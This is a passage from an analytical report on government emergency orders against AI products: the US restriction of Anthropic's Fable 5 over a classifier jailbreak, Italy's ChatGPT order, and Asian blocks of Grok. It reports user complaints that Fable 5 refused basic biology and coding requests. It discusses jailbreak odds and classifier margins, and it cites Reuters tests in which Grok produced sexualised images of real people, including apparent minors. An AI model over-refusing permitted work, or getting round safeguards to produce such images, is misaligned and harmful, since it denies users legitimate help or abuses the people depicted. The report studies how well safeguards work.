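The officials were worried about more than one set of answers, because a method that gets a harmless answer past a filter might, with more work, get a dangerous one past it. Anthropic thought it likely that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak. Comparing Fable 5's answers with GPT-5.5's can't show how close anyone was to finding one.

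### From shutdown to return

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by 14 June, and the talks stalled two days later. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials were insisting on guardrails for Fable 5 that nobody could bypass. Many AI security experts think no developer can currently build them. If officials did make this demand, they must have dropped it, because Anthropic was still saying on 30 June that full resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

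*Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick during the negotiations while Amodei stayed in the background, which helped reduce friction. On 26 June Lutnick wrote of "significant progress" and let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to trusted partners. Bove counts more than 100 US companies and federal agencies among them. Fable 5 remained restricted, and on the same day OpenAI limited its next release at the government's request.

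The version with fewer safeguards became available again first. This makes sense if the government was mainly concerned with who could use the model, since it could vet a hundred organisations but not the general public. It also suggests that officials became comfortable with Mythos 5 more because of a list of approved users than because of a technical repair.

The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests.

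### What Anthropic changed

The main technical change was the new safety classifier, which Anthropic trained while working closely with the government. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

Programmers encountered more false alarms. *Fable's Return and Fallout* (2026), from the online-education company DeepLearning.AI, reports users' complaints that coding had become more restricted and that the model would not answer basic biology questions. Only the coding complaint is likely to stem from the new classifier, because Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology requests from the first day, for reasons unrelated to Amazon.

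Anthropic also tried to learn of the next jailbreak sooner. It opened a programme on HackerOne, where outside researchers report security flaws to companies, for people who find ways past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. It said it was creating a team to watch the main channels for such reports around the clock. Because the team monitors reports rather than users' conversations, it helps only when someone who finds a jailbreak chooses to report it. For the most severe class of jailbreak, Anthropic promised to begin deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirmed the severity. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others also started drafting a common scale for grading jailbreaks.

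Anthropic's promise of early government access covers models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security. Its technical staff would work with the government's testers, but the company set no minimum length for the tests and did not promise to hold back a release if the testers objected. Government testing was not new either. The US government had already taken part in red-teaming Fable 5 (attacking it to find its weaknesses) in the weeks before 9 June, and this did not prevent the dispute.

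The order probably caused the classifier change. Anthropic knew of Amazon's findings before the letter arrived, and its officials were arguing that they revealed no flaw. If the company believed this, it would have had little reason, without the order, to train a classifier against the technique within three weeks and annoy paying programmers by doing so.

### The safety margin

Anthropic's claim that the bypass came nowhere near dangerous territory depends on how it sets its classifiers. Some cybersecurity requests are benign, and IT Brief New Zealand lists debugging, patching, incident response and security training among them. Others are ambiguous, such as finding vulnerabilities, which attackers and defenders both do. Others, such as building a chain of exploits, are plainly harmful. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block the harmful and ambiguous requests, along with some that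 are probably benign. It calls this last group the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

To see how the margin works, suppose that a classifier scores each request from 0 for plainly innocent to 100 for plainly an attack, and that real danger starts at 60. A developer who blocks only requests scoring above 60 will miss an attack whose wording lowers its score to 50. Blocking everything above 30 stops that attack, but it also blocks many innocent requests that score between 30 and 60. Under this stricter setting, a jailbreak that lowers a request's score from 35 to 25 will succeed, but the user gains only something that was probably harmless.

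Anthropic considers all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by 30 June to be minor ones of roughly this kind. That description fits the vulnerability-finding in Amazon's report reasonably well, but it fits the exploit code less well because exploit writing is one of the things Anthropic most wants to block. Much weaker models could write that code too, though.

Blocking a known technique may do little to lower the overall risk, because an attacker who finds it blocked will try others. If ten unrelated techniques each work 30% of the time, an attacker who tries them all has about a 97% chance of succeeding with at least one. Completely blocking one of the ten lowers that chance only to about 96%.

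Real attackers may succeed less often than this, because a classifier trained on one technique may also catch similar ones, and monitoring may expose a person who tries ten techniques in a row. How far the new classifier generalises is the most important thing to find out about it. The 99% figure doesn't measure this, because it covers only the technique that Amazon reported.

Anthropic passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, an older model that could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same exploit code in the company's own tests. A person who repeats Amazon's experiment may therefore get much the same answer, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards prevent it.

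If Anthropic is right that the technique gave attackers nothing new, then blocking it can have removed very little risk, and the order did little for safety while causing programmers some difficulty. But if the technique exposed a weak barrier, as the officials say, closing one hole in it was little reason to make the model available worldwide again. The officials may have had test results that showed a stronger barrier, but Lutnick's announcement did not describe any.

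### Who measured the improvement

The 99% figure comes from Anthropic, which published it without saying how many prompts were tried, how far they departed from Amazon's wording, or how often the technique had worked before the change. The figure supports little beyond the claim that Anthropic fixed the reported problem.

CAISI seems to have done the right kind of test. According to Anthropic, which has the most to gain from the finding, CAISI's researchers examined the safeguards from before and after the order and agree that both are "extraordinarily strong". Even if this account is accurate, it doesn't show that the safeguards improved, because the praise applies equally to the old ones. If the old safeguards deserved it, the case for an emergency was weaker than officials had suggested. They could have been strong overall and still had a gap worth closing, but a reader would need CAISI's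 figures to judge its size.

Other outside tests covered the model as it was at launch. Anthropic reported that one external partner sent Fable 5 harmful requests about planning cyberattacks, developing exploits and evading defences. The model complied with none of them, even when the partner used any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. However, the partner tested only single requests, and a patient attacker would make many.

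The security company Intrinsec reported that no attack had got Fable 5 to produce malware or exploits, even under repeated pressure, and said that banning the model abroad seemed excessive. The model could still write highly convincing phishing messages and ransom notes, but the order was not about those. SecurityWeek reported a separate jailbreak claim shortly after the launch, which Anthropic disputed.

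The safeguards were therefore probably good before the government intervened, but these tests supply only the first half of a before-and-after comparison.

Anthropic commissioned more testing for its next model, Fable 5.1. Two outside organisations attacked the cybersecurity safeguards, and the AI security company Gray Swan ran automated tests. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* states that this work produced no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, as with Fable 5. The result is reassuring about the most severe jailbreaks but has little bearing on the June dispute, because Anthropic had graded the technique in Amazon's report as minor. Testers could have found several more techniques like it and still reported no critical-severity jailbreak.

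### The safeguards from July to November

Two months after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic changed the rule at the centre of the dispute. Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, may be used to find software vulnerabilities but not to develop exploits for them. Its classifiers still send some tasks to other models, including exploit writing, penetration testing (simulated break-ins) and scanning compiled programs for flaws. Most of what Amazon's researchers had needed a bypass to get from Fable 5 is therefore allowed in Fable 5.1, but the exploit code is not.

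Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards than with Fable 5. The company attributes the drop partly to greater precision and partly to the new permission to look for vulnerabilities, but doesn't say how much each contributed. Fewer mistakes by the classifier would be a technical improvement, but fewer interruptions because Anthropic forbids fewer tasks may or may not be one.

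Customers had been pressing for the change. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic had told Axios in June that it was starting conservatively and would improve the safeguards over time, so it had probably planned some loosening regardless of what the government did.

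The company also relaxed its monitoring. On the night of the shutdown, it had cited its 30-day retention of customer data as a way to investigate and stop jailbreaks. In September it announced a replacement for business customers that stores the data in the customer's own cloud, where the customer does any human review by default. Anthropic says the replacement is state-of-the-art at preventing misuse. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with no retention, so Anthropic could not search their past traffic for the kind of slow attack it had introduced retention to catch.

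Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that cybersecurity blocks fell by about another 60% from Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's early tests, though penetration testing and exploit generation stayed blocked. Anthropic measured the first 60% fall per session in Claude Code and the second across three of its products, so the two can't be combined exactly. If the measures were the same, the total fall from Fable 5 would be about 84% (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16). The extra caution of July had clearly not lasted.

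Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as those of Fable 5.1. That could be true even though Fable 5.2 blocks less, if its classifiers have become better at telling attackers from programmers. But the model behind the safeguards also became more capable over the same months. In an Anthropic test, Mythos 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2, rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in searches for flaws in Firefox. Each successful attack could therefore do more damage, even if the same small share gets through.

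The loosening may not have been a mistake. Moussouris and the signatories of the open letter had argued from the start that finding vulnerabilities is mostly defensive work, and by September Anthropic had largely adopted their view. The Commerce Department evidently did not use its power to issue letters to stop the loosening, since Fable 5.1 went on sale on every platform and Fable 5.2 followed ten weeks later. But by then the government had mostly lost its most concrete technical gain from the order, a block on getting Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities.

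The limits on who could use Mythos lasted longer. Before the order, the government had approved access for many organisations abroad. When the controls ended, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to a set of US organisations. In September, Mythos 5.1 was also available only to US organisations, while Anthropic worked with the government on admitting foreign partners. Lutnick's letter expressed the fear that foreign military intelligence users could get the models, and these limits address that fear more directly than any filter does.

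In November Anthropic widened access again. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for Mythos through expanded verification programmes. According to Pogorelec, business customers outside the cybersecurity programme can also use Mythos 5.2, but only inside a product that scans their code for vulnerabilities.

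## Whether changes last: Italy and ChatGPT, 2023 to 2026

Italy's order against ChatGPT is the best case for testing whether a company keeps the changes it makes under an emergency order. The order dates from March 2023, while the public record on Fable 5 covers about five months. Since the order, OpenAI has replaced its models many times, changed the firm that checks Italian users' ages and beaten the Garante in court.

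### The order and the return

On 20 March 2023 a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. It also exposed names, email addresses and partial card details of some paying subscribers. The bug may have affected 440 people in Italy, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that closed its investigation. The Garante learned of the bug from the press and looked into the whole service. Its president signed the order alone, as an urgent measure, on 30 March. The order had four grounds:

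- OpenAI had not properly told people how it used their data. This included people who had never used ChatGPT but whose data was in the training material.
- It had no legal basis for training its models on personal data.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people.
- Nothing checked users' ages, although OpenAI's own terms set a minimum of 13.

After blocking Italian users, OpenAI told the Garante that it was willing to cooperate immediately, as the European Audiovisual Observatory notes. OpenAI's managers met the Garante's commissioners by video on 5 April. Six days later the Garante set nine conditions in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had to meet the first seven by 30 April to resume the service. The other two, real age verification and a public information campaign, had later deadlines.

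On 28 April OpenAI wrote that it had met the first seven, and the Garante let ChatGPT return the same day. The Garante had only suspended its order, and it reserved the right to take urgent action again if OpenAI fell short.

| Condition | What OpenAI did | Where | Latest evidence of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Explain training to users and non-users | Longer privacy policy and a page on training | Its public website | Revised policy in force February 2024 |
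| 2. Let non-users object | Online form and email address | Europe | April 2024 |
| 3. Correct or delete false personal data | Same form and address | Europe | April 2024 |
| 4. Show the notice before sign-up | Links on the home, login and registration pages | Its public website | November 2024 |
| 5. Stop citing contract as the legal basis for training | Cited "legitimate interest" | Europe | April 2024 |
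| 6. Let users refuse training | Form, then a switch in the settings | Worldwide | June 2026 |
| 7. Age gate based on declared age | Date of birth at sign-up; confirmation by existing users | Required for Italy | January 2026, for the sign-up question |
| 8. Age verification | Checks by an outside company | Italy | September 2026 |
| 9. Information campaign | Newspaper notices and an interview | Italy | The Garante rejected it in 2023 |

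### Notices and objections

On the day of the order, OpenAI's privacy policy existed only in English, and people could not easily read it before entering their sign-up details. It did not mention the people whose data OpenAI had collected from the web. OpenAI fixed most of this within a month, though Fortune (2023) reported that when ChatGPT returned, the new pages OpenAI pointed to were in English. The company kept revising the policy, and the Garante counted the later versions in OpenAI's favour when setting the fine.

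OpenAI had already made or planned some of the changes. By its own account, users could from the first day refuse to have their conversations used for training by writing to customer support, and from February 2023 they could use an online form. People who had never used ChatGPT had no such option. OpenAI confirmed at a hearing in April 2024 that it had created one for them only after the Garante intervened, which makes this one of the clearest effects of the order. OpenAI offered the new form across Europe, although the Garante had demanded it only for people connecting from Italy.

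The form's effect is harder to judge. OpenAI told the Garante that when it accepts a deletion request, it stops ChatGPT from giving out the information and filters it from the training data for future models. Neither step alters a model already trained on the data. The Garante later ordered OpenAI to report on how it handled objections and deletions, but a court annulled that order before any report was due.

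Three days before ChatGPT returned to Italy, OpenAI let users everywhere switch off their chat history, which also kept those conversations out of training. A switch is much easier to find and use than a form. ChatGPT still had a setting for refusing training in 2026, called "Improve the model for everyone" (OpenAI, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*). Since OpenAI already offered an opt-out and released the switch worldwide, the Italian order probably influenced when OpenAI released the switch more than whether it did.

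The new notices and opt-outs have lasted. OpenAI said at the 2024 hearing that the measures it added after the order had become part of how the company was built. OpenAI had reason to please the authority, which was about to decide on a fine, but its later behaviour is consistent with the claim. A notice and a form take little effort to keep, and removing them would have invited complaints to data protection authorities across Europe.

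### Legal basis and accuracy

The Garante told OpenAI to stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training. OpenAI could instead rely on consent or on legitimate interest, a GDPR ground that lets a company use data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned. OpenAI chose legitimate interest. It says it had included that basis in a draft assessment in February 2023 and in its privacy policy on 14 March, both before the order.

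To rely on consent, OpenAI would have had to ask everyone whose data it had collected from the web, which was hardly possible. Under legitimate interest, it could keep training much as before, as long as people could object. In November 2023, OpenAI told the Garante that over 99% of its pre-training data came from public sources. It said it could not exclude all personal information because a model needs some to learn how language works and to answer questions.

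This change comes close to superficial compliance, because OpenAI changed its documents far more than its use of data. In its defence, OpenAI said it filters out some personal information before and after training, and the Garante accepted this as a mitigating factor. The amount of data these filters remove is unclear, partly because the Garante redacted parts of the published decision.

On accuracy, the Garante had asked OpenAI for a way to correct false statements about people or, where this was technically impossible, to delete the data. OpenAI replied that it was still researching correction and that people could write to the company in the meantime. It later said that it tries to correct the model with further training, and otherwise blocks ChatGPT from giving information about the person. This helps only people who notice an error and complain, and many never learn what ChatGPT has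 written about them.

Eighteen months after the service returned, the Garante wrote that the accuracy problem was "tutt'altro che risolta" (far from resolved). OpenAI argued that no language model can be completely accurate, that it had warned users about errors since the launch, and that a November 2023 study had found that its models invented less information than those of its main competitors. Although the warnings help users judge what they read, a European task force of data protection authorities had concluded in May 2024 that they do not release OpenAI from its duty to work towards accurate data.

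Accuracy was also the hardest ground for a company to address in a month. The Garante implicitly accepted this when it let ChatGPT return with a complaints procedure instead of a fix.

### The information campaign

The Garante wanted a campaign on radio, television and the internet and in newspapers by 15 May 2023, with the content agreed in advance. The campaign was meant to tell Italians that OpenAI had probably collected their data and that they could have it deleted.

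On the last day allowed, OpenAI reported that *La Repubblica* had printed an interview with Mira Murati, the company's chief technology officer, and that OpenAI had bought space for educational material in that newspaper and in *La Stampa*. It had also added a page to its website and proposed an educational video that the Garante would help publish.

The Garante objected strongly three days later because OpenAI had not agreed any of this with it beforehand. OpenAI then offered to arrange messages on national television and radio. In June the Garante replied that the plans fell below its expectations and would probably not reach the intended public. It also refused to let OpenAI use its logo. OpenAI later called this a misunderstanding and said that it had no marketing department at the time and just over a month to organise everything.

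Both explanations may be true, but the condition still failed, and its failure weakened another condition, the form for non-users. That form is of little use to people who do not know that OpenAI holds their data. The Garante pointed out that non-users received no other notice, and someone who has never opened ChatGPT is unlikely to read its privacy policy.

The Garante let ChatGPT keep running and pursued the campaign issue in its ordinary investigation, which took until November 2024, though it could have blocked the service again. Its restraint is understandable, because a new block would have cut off 1.8 million monthly users (the Garante's figure for March 2023) over a dispute about advertising. But once a service is back, a regulator's threat to block it again over a smaller condition is not very credible.

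### The fine and the court ruling

The Garante decided the case on 2 November 2024 and announced the result on 20 December. It fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.58% of the company's worldwide revenue in 2023. Of that, €9 million was for the failures on transparency, legal basis and age checks, and €320,000 was for not reporting the March 2023 breach to the Garante. The remaining €5.68 million, more than a third of the total, was for the earlier campaign. OpenAI also had to run a new six-month campaign, approved in advance by the Garante.

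Most of the fine concerned the period before the emergency order. The Garante examined the privacy policy and the lack of age checks as they stood on 30 March 2023, so its decision did not assess OpenAI's later fixes. OpenAI had asked for leniency because the violations were short, but the Garante refused, saying they had ended only because of its emergency intervention.

OpenAI's appeal automatically suspended the new campaign. In March 2025 the court in Rome also suspended the fine, on condition that the company guarantee the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision because the Garante was no longer the right authority by the time it ruled.

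Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" rule, a company with a base in the EU deals mainly with the data protection authority of the country where that base is. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the order, and the Irish authority formally recognised it on 15 February 2024. The Garante had opened its penalty proceedings in January 2024, while it still had jurisdiction. It argued that it kept jurisdiction over violations that had ended by February 2024, and sent only the continuing ones, including accuracy, to Ireland.

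The court rejected this distinction. The deciding factor was who had authority when the final decision was made, so the Garante should have handed over the entire file. Other European authorities with cases against OpenAI had done so. The judge made each side bear its own costs because the question was new.

The judge did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law, a point the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga stress, according to PPC Land. Wilson Sonsini's *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026) describes the allegations as issues from ChatGPT's early days; the law firm lists OpenAI as its client. In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up the allegations, but adds that in practical terms the Garante suffered a defeat on the merits.

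The Garante says on its website that it has "temporarily removed" the decision. ADVANT Nctm writes that the ruling has ended the Italian case "for now". The Garante can challenge such rulings only in the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court.

Neither the fine against OpenAI nor the second campaign now stands. The judgment did not annul the emergency order of March 2023 or the conditions of April, which the Garante issued while OpenAI had no recognised base in the EU. The changes that OpenAI has kept since March 2026 are interesting evidence because they outlasted the penalty.

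### Age checks

OpenAI's April 2023 age gate gave children weak protection, though the Garante had only ever meant it as a stopgap. The Garante had asked for a gate that excluded everyone who declared an age under 18. OpenAI's version refused anyone who gave an age under 13, but admitted those aged 13 to 17 if they ticked a box saying a parent had agreed. A 12-year-old could get in by typing an earlier year of birth. The Garante nonetheless accepted the gate on the day OpenAI described it, which left little time for testing unless officials had seen it earlier.

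The eighth and most serious condition required OpenAI to propose a way of keeping out under-13s, and under-18s without parental consent, and to start using it by 30 September 2023. On 31 May, OpenAI sent the Garante a list of options, including Italy's public digital identity system, credit cards and a specialist company. The Garante replied that OpenAI was responsible for choosing. On 29 September, OpenAI announced that it had hired Yoti, an age-verification company.

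After a short trial, OpenAI offered Italian users three ways to verify their age through Yoti. Yoti could estimate their age from a selfie, compare a selfie with an identity document, or check a credit card in their name with a temporary 30-pence charge. It passed only the result to OpenAI. The selfie estimate was off by 1.79 years on average, according to OpenAI, so some 16- and 17-year-olds would pass as adults, but few young children would.

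The Garante's order almost certainly caused the Yoti age checks. OpenAI told the Garante that neither Italian law nor the GDPR required age verification and that it had complied voluntarily, to go beyond market practice. But its data protection assessment for the system covered only users in Italy, and a company raising its standards voluntarily would have had little reason to limit the change to one country.

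Some users had trouble with the checks. In *ChatGPT Age verification issue*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, someone complained that Yoti kept returning them to the start and that ChatGPT asked for the check again every day. In another thread, *Account disabled*, a user had lost access after missing the check, and a second user blamed the Italian government's requirements. Two threads can't show how common such problems were, but they suggest that OpenAI enforced the rule against real accounts.

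Italy still has its own age-check procedure, which has become stricter since 2023. According to OpenAI's help page *Why am I being asked to verify my age?*, online in September 2026, a company called Persona now runs the checks in Italy. Persona may ask users there for both a live selfie and an identity document, whereas in 2023 a selfie alone could be enough. OpenAI deactivates accounts that miss the Italian deadline and requires a parent or guardian to complete the check for users aged 13 to 17.

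The Italian checks still have gaps. A new user can apparently chat for a while before the deadline arrives, and the parental step may confirm only that some adult took part. But OpenAI kept the checks during the six months after it won in court. It may also be keeping them because Italian law has required parental consent since October 2025 for children under 14 to use AI services.

Outside Italy, OpenAI's age checks came much later and for other reasons. In January 2026 the company began using age prediction, in which a model estimates from an account's behaviour whether its owner is under 18. Panzer (2026), in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*, notes that the company faced seven lawsuits over psychological harm in 2025. The Decoder links the system to teenagers who had become dangerously dependent on chatbots, some of whom died. It also cites OpenAI's plan to allow adults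 more explicit content, which required the company to know who was an adult. *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points to new legal pressure from Britain's Online Safety Act and a California law passed in October 2025.

The Italian order probably did not by itself persuade OpenAI that its service needed age checks everywhere, since the company waited more than two years to introduce them. The order may have helped indirectly, because OpenAI gained experience with outside age checkers in Italy. But the worldwide system has a different purpose, which is to switch on protections for suspected teenagers. OpenAI asks for proof of age mainly from adults wrongly classified as teenagers.

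It is not known whether fewer children under 13 use ChatGPT in Italy than before the order. The Garante treated the age gate as a mitigating factor without publishing a test of how many children the gate stopped. The Italian checks have lasted and probably keep some children out, but nobody has measured whether they have reduced harm.

### Replika

The Garante's order against Replika suggests why such a measurement is needed. Replika, made by the US company Luka, is a chatbot designed to act as a friend or romantic partner. On 2 February 2023, eight weeks before the ChatGPT order, the Garante temporarily barred Luka from processing Italian users' data because it was worried about children and emotionally vulnerable people. Luka said Replika was not for minors, but asked new users only for their name, email address and gender. The chatbot also gave sexual replies that were unsuitable for children.

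Luka added an age gate after the emergency order, which concerned children's safety. In April 2025, more than two years after the order, the Garante fined the company €5 million, partly because it had no age checks at the time of the order. The authority had also run technical tests on the age-check system Luka was using by then, and found that it was still deficient in several respects.

A gate of that kind had been enough for ChatGPT to return to Italy in April 2023. Italian users got a stronger age check mainly because the Garante had set a deadline for real verification and OpenAI met it. In July 2026 the Garante fined a competitor, the US company behind Character.AI, €158,000. Character.AI lets users chat with invented characters. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* reports that the authority had again found problems with age verification and the protection of minors.

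## Whether new safeguards survive outside testing: the Grok blocks of January 2026

Outsiders tested Grok's safeguards much sooner than the Garante tested Replika's age checks. In January 2026, journalists and researchers retried abusive requests within days of each restriction xAI introduced, and a few published how often Grok complied.

### The images and how many there were

Around 29 December 2025, Elon Musk announced that X users could use Grok to edit pictures posted there, according to the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026). Users soon asked the chatbot's account, @grok, to undress women and children in real photos or pose them sexually. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Grok usually refused to make nude images but would put people in revealing clothes. The account posted its results publicly on X.

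The New York Times' *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) found that Grok had posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days. The newspaper conservatively estimated that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, estimated a higher number. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok made over 11 days. An AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the sample, or 65%, as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Applying that share to all 4.6 million images gives about 3 million sexualised images, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. CCDH's total is higher partly because it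 includes men and children.

The estimate for children is the less certain of the two, because 23,000 out of 4.6 million corresponds to only about 100 pictures in the sample, and age is hard to judge from a picture. AI Forensics, a non-profit in Paris, analysed a separate set of over 20,000 images. According to DW, more than half showed people in "minimal attire", and 2% of those people appeared to be minors. The pictures alone don't show how many adults had agreed to the edits. Still, in both large counts, the estimated number of sexualised images was in the millions.

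People could also reach Grok's image tools through a tab inside X, the website grok.com and phone apps. Pictures made there did not automatically appear on X. xAI restricted these channels at different times, which explains much of the disagreement over whether its fixes worked.

### What xAI changed, and under whose pressure

On about 2 January, Grok's account made its first promise, admitting "lapses in safeguards" and saying that urgent fixes were under way (Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). A day later, users could still make sexualized images, according to heise online's *X fails to intervene*.

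Regulators then began setting deadlines. Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*. On 8 January the European Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok, as Fortune (2026) reported. India and France had complained too.

On 12 January Ofcom opened a formal investigation. Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the same day that the government would make it a crime to supply tools for creating nude images of people without their consent. *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026) reports that Kendall also warned X that it could face a fine of up to 10% of its revenue and a court order blocking the site.

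| Date | xAI's change | Pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|
| About 4 January | Stronger filters against sexualised images of children, according to the companies' lawyers | Public outcry; Ofcom contacted X the next day |
| 9 January | Only paying users could get images from the @grok account | The Commission's order of 8 January; Ofcom's deadline |
| 14 January | @grok stopped editing real people into revealing clothes; X also promised to block the generation of such images in countries where they are illegal | Indonesian and Malaysian blocks; Ofcom's investigation; Kendall's warning |
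| 20 January | Limits on images of real people in revealing clothes for @grok, the Grok tab and grok.com worldwide, according to the companies' lawyers | Philippine block; a letter from California's attorney general |

In its letter of 16 January, California demanded that X and Grok stop generating explicit images of people without their consent. Thirty-five state attorneys general also wrote to ask how xAI planned to prevent such images.

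xAI introduced the paywall a day before any country blocked Grok, so the blocks did not cause it, though xAI may have feared one. The Philippines blocked Grok after the restrictions of 14 January, so its block did not cause them. The Indonesian and Malaysian blocks could have contributed to the restrictions. But Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images* attributes the move beyond a paywall to pressure from European regulators. Britain was also a larger problem for X that week, because Kendall had threatened a heavy fine and a block.

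The country limits are the package's clearest response to national governments. X tied them to local law, so it was reacting to the legal risk in each country as well as to bad publicity.

### The blocks and how they ended

Indonesia blocked Grok on Saturday 10 January. Alexander Sabar, a senior official at its digital ministry, said Grok had no effective safeguards to stop people making and distributing pornographic content from photos of Indonesian residents.

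Malaysia's communications regulator followed on Sunday. It considered the companies' reliance on user reports insufficient and said that Grok would stay blocked until effective safeguards were in place (Berry, 2026, *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*). This was demanding because xAI would have to stop Grok from making the images in the first place.

The Philippines announced its block on Grok on 15 January and imposed it a day later. Sagun Trajano notes that the country treated Grok's ability to digitally undress people as a cybercrime, in the same category as the online sexual exploitation of children.

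The Philippine block was the last to start and the first to end. It lasted from 16 to 21 January, according to ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026). AFP's *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026) reports that xAI had told the government it would modify Grok for the local market, with changes including the "total exclusion of pornographic content". Renato Paraiso, deputy head of the government's cybercrime centre, said officials had checked xAI's safeguards and were satisfied.

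This government is the only one of the three that clearly claimed to have examined the fix before restoring access. The statements ContentAsia quotes leave out what officials tried and how often Grok refused. They cite findings from a joint technical assessment, but those findings concern Grok's earlier behaviour and other countries' reactions to it.

Malaysian officials met representatives of X and Grok on 21 January and restored access by the end of that week. The regulator said it had received confirmation that the platform had added preventive measures. It did not name the measures, and "confirmation" could mean anything from a technical test to a letter from X.

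Indonesia waited until 1 February to restore access to Grok, and was open about doing so before it had finished its checks. The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026) reports that X Corp had submitted a written commitment with concrete steps to prevent abuse. Sabar called the commitment "the basis for evaluation, not the end of the supervision process". The ministry would keep verifying X's measures and could suspend Grok again if it found violations.

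### What happened when outsiders tried again

The paywall of 9 January did very little. The Verge used free accounts to test the Grok website, the app and the tab inside X, and all three still edited pictures on request, in one case producing a full "nudify". Henry Ajder, an expert on deepfakes, told Fortune that limiting the feature to subscribers would not stop people making the images, since anyone could buy a month's subscription. The paywall did stop non-subscribers from using the @grok account, which probably reduced the number of public images.

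The clearest improvement was on X itself. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that its measure of such images on X fell from more than half in its earlier analysis to below 10% by 13–14 January. The fall had happened by the day X announced its technical restrictions, so the paywall, or limits that X had not yet announced, may account for part of it.

However, AI Forensics found that Grok could still produce full nudity and sexual acts on grok.com and in the app. Euronews' *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026) reports that an "overwhelming majority" of the user-generated content the group analysed in mid-January depicted nudity or sexual activity. Some of this may have been legitimate, because xAI offered a "spicy mode" for adult content. But on 19 January, two weeks after xAI says it strengthened its filters against images of minors, the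 group was still finding images of people it suspected were minors. It reported these images to French regulators.

The Dutch judgment quotes a test that the Guardian published on 16 January. Guardian reporters turned photos of fully clothed women into short videos of them stripping to bikinis, and posted one on X without any sign of moderation. The restrictions announced two days earlier covered pictures edited by the @grok account, so someone could make a video elsewhere and upload it.

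Reuters ran the most informative test, because it counted failures as well as successes. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* describes how nine reporters in the United States and Britain gave Grok clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) on 14–16 January. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had told Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the pictures to degrade the person.

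On 27–28 January the reporters tried again, and Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests (67%). Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed something or the difference was random. If nothing had changed and each request were independent, a gap this large would occur at least one time in ten. The gap is therefore weak evidence of progress, even though the second batch came a week after xAI says it extended its safeguards worldwide. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so the results don't show how well Grok blocked those.

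Reuters gave the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused every time. Grok's new safeguards, which failed two times in three, were therefore much less effective than those its competitors already had.

The Reuters figures also weaken the case for lifting the blocks when the governments did. Malaysia and the Philippines had already restored access by the second batch, and Indonesia did so four days later. Malaysia had insisted on effective safeguards, which is hard to reconcile with Grok complying with most of the reporters' requests.

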